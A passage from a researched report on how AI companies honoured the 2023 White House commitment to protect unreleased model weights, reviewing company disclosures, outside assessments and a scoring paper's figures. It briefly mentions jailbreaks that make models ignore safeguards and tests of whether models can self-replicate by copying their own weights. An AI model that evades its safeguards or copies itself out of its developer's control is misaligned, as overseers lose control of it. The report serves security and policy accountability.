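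Amazon accompanied that statement with principles including least privilege, need-to-know (people see only what their task requires) and separation of duties, so that no single person controls a whole process. The White House text calls for least privilege under access control. Amazon's most concrete rule is that no engineer can add code to a product until another engineer has inspected it. This makes it harder for a lone employee to plant a back door, but it doesn't stop someone who already has permission to read the weights from copying them, because copying a file requires no new code.

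The White House listed Titan among the released models in July, which put it outside the promise's scope, even though Amazon was still offering Titan Text, the family's text generator, to selected customers as a limited preview in October. Amazon had also concluded that Titan added no safety risk beyond that of internet access alone. If that was right, a theft of Titan would have been mostly a commercial loss.

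Amazon published *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) close to the first anniversary of the commitments. It covers responsible AI broadly and mentions more than 70 internal and external offerings in that area. It seems to have added little about weights, because the reviewers were looking for such evidence and instead credited Amazon for an April 2024 post from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

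#### Whose weights does AWS protect?

The AWS post is about Nitro, the system beneath the servers AWS rents out. One physical machine can serve several customers, and a layer of software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. According to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024), AWS called the security of weights "paramount to protecting your data", referring to customers' own weights and data.

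AWS listed three requirements for a secure AI system. The cloud provider's operators must have no way to reach a customer's weights or data. Customers must be able to load weights into the hardware while keeping them out of reach of their own staff and software. Devices must encrypt what they send one another over any link accessible from outside. AWS wrote that Nitro keeps its operators out and lets customers remove their own staff's access.

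AWS says that nobody at the company has a mechanism for getting into the Nitro servers on which customers run their work, and that NCC Group, an independent cybersecurity firm, has validated the design. It makes a similar claim about Mantle, a newer system for running models on its Bedrock service, though that claim is about customers' data. AWS also markets the protection of weights as a product. It recommends Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments within a server, to developers of medical language models who want hospitals to use a model without being able to copy it.

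This is relevant to the White House commitment because some of AWS's business partners also signed it. In 2023 Bedrock offered models from Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI and Meta alongside Titan. Where Anthropic's models run on Nitro servers, the design locks out the cloud provider's administrators, whom Anthropic's two-party control can't stop by itself. NCC Group's review also supports the claim independently, and few of the signatories' reported measures have such outside support. But a review of the design doesn't show that every machine follows it.

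If Amazon trains its own models on Nitro servers, Nitro keeps AWS's operators away from the weights, but Amazon's model developers, like any AWS customer, still decide who among themselves may copy them. AWS also offers a way to lock developers out, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found no evidence that Amazon gives access only to the people needed to train its models. It also found no insider-threat programme specific to Nova, the Amazon model family it examined. The paper credited Amazon with securing weights on the basis of a post about protecting customers' weights.

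In slides for a National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop on secure software, AWS (2024) described weights as "sensitive data with no need for direct human access". The White House text allows access for anyone whose job requires it, but on AWS's view hardly any job does, since software can load the weights and people can use the model through that software. The description is an example in a list of recommended practices, not a report of what Amazon had done with Titan or Nova.

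### Inflection

Inflection, the smallest of the first-round signatories, made a chatbot called Pi. In its 2023 policy on frontier safety, it reported limiting access to data and code. The reviewers did not count this towards the promise because they treat weights as a separate kind of asset. In an AI company, "data" usually means what the model learns from or what users type, and a rule for training data need not apply to the finished model. Inflection may still have meant to include weights, since a file of weights is also data. The reviewers found nothing on insider threats or on a secure environment for weights.

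In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, together with most of its staff. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection continued operating, shifted to selling AI to businesses, and later offered a model named Inflection 3.0.

The drafters of the commitment do not seem to have considered how an episode like this tests the protection of weights. When most employees leave for another company at the same time, somebody has to close their accounts and check what they copied, and many of the people who would normally do that may be leaving too. A licence can also put a second copy of the weights with another company, whose rules then matter as much as the developer's. It helps that Microsoft had signed the same commitment, but the commitment contains no rule about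 licensing or transferring weights, so a buyer that had not signed would have had no obligation to the White House to protect them.

### Meta and the open-weight developers

Meta said little at first about its protections. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that Meta, in its answer to the British request, said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. The study gives the same reason, word for word, for not crediting Meta with limiting access to weights, so it is unclear whether Meta had addressed access at all. The reviewers also found no security practice that Meta linked to the weights of its Llama models.

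The reviewers examined Llama 3.3, a model that anyone could download. Meta had no reason to guard the weights after publishing them, but this defence does not cover the period before publication.

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights on June 1, and an employee leaks them on May 1. The leak is the kind of "unsanctioned release" that the third commitment is meant to prevent, even though the company planned to make the same file public a month later. In May the company is still testing the model. If the tests show that it could help someone build a biological weapon, the company could cancel the publication, but the leak would make cancelling pointless. Security before release therefore protects the company's decision about whether to release, which matters most when the model turns out to be dangerous.

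The leaked file may also differ from the published one. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and many of these copies work. Some predate the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, though this matters less than it might seem because people can quickly strip the safeguards from a published model, as happened with Llama 2. After a company publishes one version, the promise still applies to any unpublished versions within its scope.

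Companies never publish some of their models, perhaps because the models failed a safety test or because the company wants to sell access to them, so publication never ends the duty to protect their weights. An open-weight developer with several such models needs much the same protection as OpenAI or Google, and may have less practice in providing it.

Once the weights are public, other companies that host the model choose which safeguards to add. Microsoft and Amazon offered Llama 2 on their clouds in 2023. Microsoft wrote that it had turned on its content-safety system by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted, to reduce misuse and mistakes. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave such a system out.

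#### From the 2025 framework to Muse

Under Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, the company will not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold. It will limit access to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and exfiltration. If a model reaches the "critical" threshold, Meta will stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and secure the model as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

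The framework comes much closer to the access-control duty than the 2023 statement did, because it specifies roughly who may keep access. But the phrase "commercially practicable" lets cost limit the protection of the most dangerous models. The restrictions also depend on an assessment. Until Meta has assessed a model, nobody knows which threshold it meets, even though the weights already exist and a larger group of employees may be working with them.

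In 2026 Meta moved to proprietary models, which it calls Muse. This gives thieves more reason to steal its models and Meta more to lose if they succeed. Anyone who wanted Llama could wait for Meta to publish it, and competitors could then study it for free. A proprietary Muse model would have to be stolen, and a stolen copy would give competitors something Meta is trying to keep to itself.

Proprietary weights also have to be protected for longer. An open-weight model's weights are secret only from the first training run until publication, but a proprietary model's must stay secret for as long as the model has any value, which may be years. During that time they have to sit on the machines that answer users' requests. Meta ran Llama on such machines too, but a copy taken from them after publication would have been worth nothing. With Muse, Meta has to secure the environment for "working with"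 weights every day.

The ambiguity of "unreleased" also starts to matter for Meta. Whether the duty ended at a product's launch made little practical difference for Llama, because publishing the weights would have ended it anyway. On the narrower reading, the commitment stops covering a Muse model on the day people can use it. Meta wrote its 2023 statement and its 2025 framework while it was still publishing its leading models, so they are a poor guide to how it protects a model whose weights must stay secret throughout its commercial life. Meta may also have to keep some models' weights secret while publishing others, and make sure the files don't get mixed up.

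### The later signatories

Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, which signed in September 2023, also let people download the flagship models that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examined. These companies had earlier versions and unpublished successors to protect, and the study found no account of how they did it. Most of what it found on the later signatories was related to the security of weights but did not directly address it.

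Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, pointed to SOC 2, the general security audit that OpenAI also cites. It also said that only authorised employees whose role requires it can use its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. The reviewers answered that securing the infrastructure is not the same as securing the weights. They are correct, if a little severe, since people without access to the infrastructure can't easily reach the weights if Cohere keeps them there. But Cohere's rule doesn't distinguish between employees who need to copy a model and those who need access only for other work, such as repairing a billing server.

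IBM offers customers a product for managing privileged accounts (those with unusually broad permissions), and Nvidia offers Morpheus, a toolkit for detecting threats. The reviewers found that neither company clearly disclosed using such measures for its own models, IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Nemotron. Salesforce likewise offers customers insider-threat detection without indicating that it uses it for its own AI systems. Companies that sell such tools probably protect their own models too, but their product pages show only that they are able to, not that they have done so as promised.

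Apple's case resembles that of AWS. The reviewers found that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from users' devices, does not address the security of model weights. The system is a serious piece of security engineering, but it aims to keep users' data private, which is a different task from protecting Apple's models from theft.

For three other companies, Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI, the reviewers found no relevant evidence on any part of the weight-security commitment. Adobe was more open about other aspects of its AI. It had extended its bug bounty to Firefly, its image generator, and published a list of Firefly's known limitations. Three explanations fit the silence on weight security equally well. A company may have done nothing, it may have good security reasons for keeping quiet about its defenses, or it may have had no occasion to write about them, since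 the British request had prompted the first-round companies to do so and the later ones had no similar deadline.

#### Companies without a frontier model

Some signatories may have had little to report. Palantir sells data-analysis software, and its AI product is a platform for using models within an organisation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* credited it with meeting the commitment by default because, to the reviewers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. A company with no unreleased weights of its own has no access to restrict and no storage to secure.

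Such a company may still handle other developers' models. The reviewers acknowledge that Scale AI, for instance, tests them before launch. Testers can often work through an interface without touching the weights, but any who get a copy, or a password that gives access to one, become a potential insider threat to the developer. The White House text does little to address this, since it describes weights as "core intellectual property for their business", which most naturally means each company's own. The developer therefore has to control what its contractors may do, and a contractor's signature on the same document adds very little protection.

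It would make more sense to assign the duty to whoever stores or runs the weights. Microsoft uses a similar principle in its guidance for cloud customers, where responsibility for security generally lies with whoever performs the task. Amazon would then be responsible for the models it hosts as well as its own, and Palantir for any weights on its platform. The reviewers similarly recommend fitting commitments to a particular company or to its role in the supply chain. They point out that the White House did this in separate 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, where Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

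One advantage of using the same text for every company, which the reviewers also acknowledge, is that it could become useful if a company that trains no powerful models today begins to do so. Even then, the September scope clause would be a problem, because a company training its first model has no earlier model of its own to compare it with.

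## How did outside reviewers judge progress after one year?

A day after the first anniversary of the White House ceremony, MIT Technology Review published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a point-by-point check of the eight commitments. The reporter, Melissa Heikkilä, asked the seven first-round signatories what they had done. Six replied, but Inflection did not, perhaps because most of its staff had left for Microsoft four months earlier.

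On protecting weights, the companies mostly named the kinds of measures they had already described publicly, such as Microsoft's encryption and Anthropic's limits on access. Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for flaws, and on watermarking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. But she saw no meaningful transparency or accountability. According to the Benton Institute's abstract of the survey, it was also unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps without the commitments.

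That doubt is at least as strong for weights, because companies had commercial reasons to guard them. Anthropic announced two-party control four days after the ceremony, so it had presumably started planning this beforehand. Microsoft expanded its Secure Future Initiative after intruders broke into its systems, and the break-in may have influenced the company more than the commitment did. The commitment could still have had some effect, for instance by helping a security team secure its budget, but this would be hard to detect in a survey of companies.

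The outside experts were lukewarm. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, saw "some good practices towards their own products" (reprinted by the university's School of Information) but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, saw progress and room for improvement, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, another reviewer, later co-wrote *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which gave the sixteen signatories an average of 17% on weight security.

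### Technical compliance

The same month, the AI newsletter Transformer published a harsher assessment, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Its main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who scores AI companies on safety on his website, AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

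His best example was the bug bounty, one way of meeting the fourth commitment. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. The article treats OpenAI's exclusion as a failure to meet the commitment, but Stein-Perlman also told the newsletter that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies". The commitment is vague enough to support either reading.

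Testing was the other weak point. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate, an ability the White House text explicitly mentions. Meta answered that it assessed its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cited, OpenAI had compressed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

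The article does not discuss the protection of weights. A test for self-replication comes closest, since a model that copies itself has to copy its weights, but such a test measures what the model can do, not how well the company protects the weights.

Stein-Perlman's method would also be hard to apply to weights. A company has to publish the rules of its bug bounty so that people can take part, which lets anyone see what the bounty excludes, but it has no similar reason to publish a list of the employees who may copy a model. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what they were testing for. He thought the companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. The public had even less information about how companies protected weights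 than about their red-teaming.

### The argument for voluntary promises

A White House spokesperson was more positive, praising the companies in response to the anniversary survey. Four days after the survey appeared, the administration announced that Apple had also signed the commitments.

Several people told Transformer that the commitments had been a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. The speed is hard to dispute, since a year later the United States still had no binding rules to make companies follow through. CITRIS noted that an executive order had meanwhile expanded the scope of the commitments. Amazon's vice president of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, called them "a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments abroad, although he was defending an arrangement his own company had joined.

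Another argument for voluntary measures is that they let policymakers see a policy tried out before writing it into law. This works fairly well for some of the measures on weights. A legislator could read OpenAI's account of expiring permissions or Anthropic's account of two-party control and ask whether every developer should have them. But companies have to publish enough detail for others to copy, and most signatories had published almost nothing about how they protected weights. Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, lawmakers could see the design but not how often it failed or how much it slowed researchers down.

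Some supporters of voluntary measures wanted to go further. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". In Senate testimony that September, David Evan Harris (2024) called the commitments positive steps but insufficient. He argued that when one technology company acts responsibly, a less responsible one takes its place. His example was Facebook, which reduced viral videos in 2018 and left an opening for TikTok.

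This argument is weaker for weights than for viral videos, because a company that protects its weights also protects its own investment. It becomes stronger as the protection becomes more burdensome. Requiring a second person's approval takes a few minutes, but defending against a foreign intelligence service could slow all of a company's research, and a rival that skipped those defenses would gain an advantage.

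Miller (2024) reported in November, in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, that the companies still said they were working to fulfil their promises. By then, former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

### How the companies' British answers scored

The earliest outside judgement on weights in particular comes from a review of the safety policies that companies gave the British government in October 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, left out Inflection and compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the government's own document, some of which concerned the security of weights.

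Fifteen people took part in the scoring, including academics, specialists in AI regulation and at least one security practitioner. At least two people assigned and checked each score. A company received two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed, for a maximum of 84 points. A company whose policy was unclear on every practice would therefore have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta did.

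| Company | Overall score | Reviewers' comment on security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | None |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | None |
| Microsoft | 75% | Excellent, but could show more commitment to securing weights |
| OpenAI | 74% | Slightly weaker than the others |
| Amazon | 58% | Particularly strong on the physical security of data centres |
| Meta | 48% | Lost points on securing weights |

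The overall scores are a poor guide to security. Amazon came fifth despite its strong section on data centres, mainly because it wrote little about reporting and sharing information. Anthropic came first partly because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the only such policy any of the six had published. Its short answer on weights does not seem to have lowered its score much. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues complained mildly that Anthropic's answers were spread over several web pages.

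Microsoft received the strongest praise for security, although it had written only one sentence about protecting weights specifically. Its general defenses seem to have impressed the reviewers, but they noted the lack of multi-party authorization, such as Anthropic's two-party control.

OpenAI's lower mark shows a problem with the method, which scored how clearly each policy matched the practices. Eight months later, the company described a system in which several people must approve access to weights. The reviewers could not tell whether that system already existed in October 2023. If it did, OpenAI lost points for not having written about it; otherwise, the mark was fair.

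The reviewers connected Meta's low marks on weights and on misuse with its support for publishing models, and quoted the government's view that a developer who publishes weights has less control over how people use them. That is a reasonable criticism under the British practices. But the White House commitment allows a company to publish its weights when it chooses, so a low mark on weights does not show that Meta had broken the commitment.

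The standard was also looser than the term "best practice" suggests, because the UK Government wrote that companies would be "best placed to determine their applicability". A company could leave out a practice because it had judged, rightly or wrongly, that the practice did not apply. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, also reviewed the policies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It found most of the government's requests reasonable but argued that the company policies did not address some priorities at all.

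### AI Lab Watch and the threat from states

Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Cambridge-led review, started AI Lab Watch in April 2024 and ran it alone and without funding. He listed safety measures that AI companies should take and scored each company on them. Under his announcement, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), a commenter suggested that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but replied that it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security "with objective criteria based on public information", and asked for suggestions. Another commenter said that Google, unlike other companies, reliably used physical security keys for logging in, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

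By July 2025, AI Lab Watch had a category called "Prep for extreme security". It covered whether companies were preparing to protect weights and code, even from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, by the time AI greatly speeds up research. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 5%, Anthropic 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. Stein-Perlman warned that the scores were largely judgement calls and that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", so the gap between 5% and 3% means very little.

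Microsoft went from "excellent" in 2023 to zero in 2025, though there was no sign that its security had worsened. The Cambridge-led group assessed whether Microsoft's policy matched sensible current practice, while Stein-Perlman assessed whether the company was preparing for an attack by a major power. The White House commitment requires much less than his standard, so a company could score zero with him and still have kept its promise.

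In a later assessment, written after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 measures, AI Lab Watch compared the companies' published plans using RAND's security levels. These range from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker they should stop, with SL5 meant for the most capable states. Stein-Perlman concluded that the companies were planning for only SL3 or SL4 when their models become powerful. He did not think SL5 was necessary yet, but he expected it to take a couple of years to build, so companies would have to start before they needed it.

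His criticisms of the three leading developers were quite specific:

- OpenAI's standard for "High" risk models was so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company met it. To him its themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better.
- Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4 for different capabilities, but gave no details that made the plans credible and no way to hold the company to them.
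- Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was supposed to protect against most attackers, but excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, as well as insiders who can request access to systems that process weights.

The exclusion of insiders bears most directly on the White House commitment. Stein-Perlman argued that it probably covers many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gets the same opportunity to steal the weights. He also reported that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute, and inferred that it probably did so because it could not meet the earlier version. The exception does not by itself break the 2023 promise, since a company can run a detection programme without claiming that it would stop every insider. But it is an unusually clear sign of how hard it still was to guard against insiders two years later.

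The companies had also begun to rely more on their security when they argued that their products were safe. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now acknowledged their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies responded partly by claiming that extremists could not steal the weights, and he questioned that claim. He stopped maintaining the website in September 2025, according to a notice on its scorecard.

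### The evidence behind the verdicts

Heikkilä relied partly on interviews with the companies, the Cambridge-led group read the companies' policies, and Stein-Perlman used public information. A reviewer can use such material to establish that a company left a subject out, that its rule has an exception, or that its plan would not stop a foreign state even if it worked perfectly. The criticisms of Anthropic's exception and OpenAI's vague standard are convincing because they concern the companies' wording. Praise is harder to support. The reviewers who called Microsoft's security controls excellent had read a description of them but had not tested them.

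The reviewers were not fully independent of one another either. The Cambridge-led group included both Stein-Perlman and Jeffrey Ladish, who had earlier helped build Anthropic's information security team, according to *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024). In 2024, Ladish judged that most AI companies were at SL2 or SL3 and that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, according to a summary of his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He had left Anthropic in 2022, so he made this estimate as an informed outsider.

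A few critics drew on current insiders. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had studied AI risks for the US State Department. Harris said an insider had told him that a security official at one laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. This reasoning is poor, since a thief may prefer to use a stolen model secretly. However, the account is third-hand and the newspaper did not name the laboratory, so the account is not evidence against any particular signatory.

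Later reviewers had little more access to the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has graded companies in a series of safety indexes. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel for the December 2025 edition used public material and answers to a questionnaire, which only five of the eight companies had returned. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and warned that even the leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments. Reviewers can spot such a retreat when a company rewrites a published policy, but they could miss a company quietly giving more employees access to its weights, because that would not require a change to the policy's text.

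## What did the item-by-item scoring of sixteen companies find?

The reviewers of 2023 and 2024 each looked at a handful of companies. Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard University, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test taken from the wording of a commitment, and scored every company on every indicator.

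Overall, the companies earned slightly more than half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, although the paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for the commitment on outside reporting of vulnerabilities. The highest was 92.2%, for watermarking and other ways of showing where content came from.

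### How the reviewers turned promises into scores

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the reviewers took indicators directly from the text of the commitments and wrote a scoring criterion for each. They refined a criterion whenever they disagreed about a score. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators, depending on its wording. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so a company's overall score depends much more on what it publishes about its models than on how it protects them. Meta, for example, scored 67% overall with no points for weight security.

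The three weight-security indicators cover the duties to keep weights in a secure environment, detect insider threats and control access. No indicator covers the remaining duty, to treat weights as core intellectual property. That omission is sensible, because it is hard to think of a document that would prove a company values its weights in this way.

A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. The reviewers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They considered this fairer because it let each company control its own score. They first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. Then they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. They stopped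 collecting evidence on December 31, 2024.

According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, two of its four authors independently scored all 480 combinations and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 combinations (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they agreed. The authors call the 75.6% rate substantial agreement. But each combination had only two possible answers, so two people scoring by coin flip would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement.

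The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to companies' uneven documentation of what they do. Both problems affect weight security. The paper reports a single agreement rate for all the indicators, so the scores on weight security may have been more or less contentious than the rest.

### The three tests

For indicators about a particular model, the reviewers looked at each company's flagship, the model they judged most prominent or most capable at the end of 2024. Anthropic's was the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's was o1, and Microsoft's was Phi-4. The criteria for weight security were as follows.

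| Indicator | What the company's documents had to show |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for weights | Security controls that protect the weights of its models |
| Insider threat detection programme | A detection programme that covers its models or AI services |
| Limits on access to weights | A restriction of access to authorised staff whose role requires it, specifically for weights |

The reviewers did not count general good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity as evidence for the first test. For access, they also did not count restrictions on data and code, which they treat as different assets. These exclusions follow from the commitment, which covers weights rather than company computers in general. They also keep the test from becoming trivial, because any large technology company can document its firewalls.

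In one respect, though, the rule is stricter than the promise, under which companies only had to protect their weights as well as their most valuable secrets. A company that keeps its weights behind the same strong defenses as its other secrets has arguably kept the promise, but it would still score zero unless it had published something specifically about weights.

### The results

| Company | Security practices | Insider threats | Access | Points |
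|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Inflection, Meta | No | No | No | 0 of 3 each |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0 of 3 each |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 3 of 3 |

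The first-round signatories earned 8 of their 21 points, or 38% (calculated here from the paper's scores). Among the later signatories, Palantir received its points without any evidence, and the others earned none of their 24.

First-round companies also did better on the commitments as a whole, averaging 69% against 45% for the companies that signed in September 2023. The paper suggests that the first group may have had more time to publish, but considers it more likely that its business practices fitted the commitments better. The British government's request of October 2023 probably also helped the first group's scores on weight security. Microsoft earned both of its points for the answer it prepared for the British summit, so without that request it might have scored zero with the same security in place.

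All five companies with evidence behind their points belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Meta was the only member without a point. The same five were among the eight companies that had published material about how they were meeting the commitments. The other three, Meta, Inflection and Salesforce, earned no point. Publishing such material seems to have been close to necessary for earning a point on weights, but it was not enough.

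### How good is the evidence behind each point?

OpenAI's two points have the best support. The reviewers relied mainly on its June 2024 account of its research environment, which describes AccessManager and other protections specific to weights. They found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. OpenAI mentioned detection measures in the same account but withheld the details, so this score depends on how much a company has to disclose before its measures count as a programme.

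Only Anthropic received a point for insider threats. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* bases the point on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose ASL-2 security standard indicates that an insider-risk programme exists. However, the source cited beside the score is the July 2023 post on securing frontier models, which describes no such programme. This looks like a citation error. The point may well be correct, but the evidence for it indicates only that a programme exists, not how "robust" it is.

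Anthropic's point for security practices comes from the same post, so the reviewers gave credit for measures the company was still introducing. Meta got no credit for saying it intended to detect insider threats. The difference between starting a measure and planning one is slight when the only evidence in both cases is the company's own description.

The reviewers denied Anthropic the point for access because its policy mentions tools for managing access without tying them to weights. That seems harsh, because under the first indicator they had already accepted that Anthropic was introducing two-party control specifically to protect weights. If they had also counted two-party control toward the access point, Anthropic would have received full marks.

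Microsoft's points rest on weaker evidence. The evidence for its security practices is little more than the single sentence it wrote about weights in 2023. That was more than a year before the cut-off date, so the sentence is at best evidence of a general policy that Microsoft may have applied to Phi-4. The evidence for access includes the log of physical entry to data centres.

The paper's results section also credits both OpenAI and Microsoft with a secure research environment dedicated to model security. The justifications for Microsoft's individual scores mention no such environment, so the paper may have mistakenly applied OpenAI's evidence to both companies. The conference version is worded slightly more carefully than the longer one, reporting that the companies "state" they create these environments.

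Google's point is the hardest to reconcile with the criteria. The reviewers awarded it for limiting access to necessary staff, based on a Google document about protecting its production services. Google's rule is general, but the criterion requires one specific to weights. The reviewers rejected Cohere's very similar rule because it concerned infrastructure, not weights. They should probably have given the point to both companies or to neither.

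The reviewers found no clear indication that Google ran a programme to detect insider threats to Gemini, its flagship model. Google DeepMind had told the British government about a group dedicated to insider threat and abuse. The entry for this score cites no document, so the reviewers may have missed that answer or rejected it because the group covers the whole company.

Amazon's single point comes from the AWS post about customers' weights. Amazon's brief statement to the British government about the weights of its Titan models would have fitted the commitment better, because Amazon had trained those models itself.

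By a rough calculation, these decisions could put the sixteen companies' combined score anywhere from 10% to 25%, leaving out Palantir's default points. A strict reviewer might take away Google's point, Amazon's point and Microsoft's point for access, which would leave 5 of 48 points. A lenient reviewer might reach 12 by keeping all three and adding four more, for access at Anthropic and Cohere and for insider threats at Google and Microsoft. Microsoft had claimed to monitor its AI environments for internal threats. The ranking of individual companies would change a good deal, but most signatories would have few points or none under either reviewer.

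### Why the paper has two averages

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives the average score for weight security as 17% in the abstract of its conference version and 22.9% in its results section. Both places report that eleven companies scored zero, and the results section adds that no company received full marks. The two averages can't both be correct for the same set of scores.

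The difference comes from Palantir. The reviewers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, so they gave it all three points by default in their detailed score tables. Sixteen companies scored on three indicators can earn a total of 48 points, and the average depends on how Palantir is counted (the last row is a calculation that does not appear in the paper).

| Treatment of Palantir | Points | Average | Companies with zero |
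|---|---|---|---|
| Three default points | 11 of 48 | 22.9% | 10 |
| No points | 8 of 48 | 16.7% | 11 |
| Excluded | 8 of 45 | 17.8% | 10 |

The abstract matches the second row. The results section takes its average from the first row and its number of zeros from the second.

The authors probably added the default points late and did not update everything that depended on them. A longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* supports this explanation. Its results section still gives the average as 16.7%, but its appendix already shows Palantir with three points. The longer version also lists two of the weight-security indicators among those that at most three companies met, while the conference version lists only one. Palantir's default point explains the difference, because it raises the number of companies credited with limiting access from three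 to four.

Palantir's overall score shows the same problem. Both versions report 36.7% (11 of 30 points), but the appendix gives Palantir 14 points, or 46.7%. The average across all commitments is 52% on the conference's web page, 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results section. These discrepancies don't change the paper's conclusions, but anyone who quotes the figure for weight security should mention how Palantir was treated.

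The 17% figure describes what the reviewers found better than the other published figure does. A company gets a default point when a promise doesn't apply to it. If the average includes that point, Palantir appears to be the best of the sixteen at protecting model weights, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the reviewers had no evidence about it. Excluding Palantir altogether would be cleaner still and gives nearly the same result.

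Default points had a much larger effect on the watermarking commitment. Fourteen companies got full marks there, many of them because their flagship models do not generate images or sound. The companies whose models do generate them averaged 83.9%, still the highest average for any commitment. Weight security therefore ranks lowest and watermarking highest with or without default points, but the gap between them is somewhat smaller without those points.

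It is also debatable which companies should get default points. The reviewers scored Scale AI on Donovan, a system for planning military and intelligence operations, and gave it no default points, apparently because they thought the company built some models itself. Treating Scale AI the same way as Palantir would have raised the average to 14 of 48, or 29%, without any new information about how a company protects its weights.

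### What a zero means

A zero means the reviewers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. For about half of the 37 zeros on weight security, the reviewers noted only that they had found no relevant evidence. For most of the others, they had found something related, such as a general audit or a security product for customers, but decided that it did not show what the company did with its own weights.

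The paper acknowledges that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept its promise about weights without leaving public evidence. It still argues that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were prominent and public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This is a good reason to criticise a company for its silence, but it doesn't show that the company's security is poor. Some news reports and summaries of such scores could easily give that impression.

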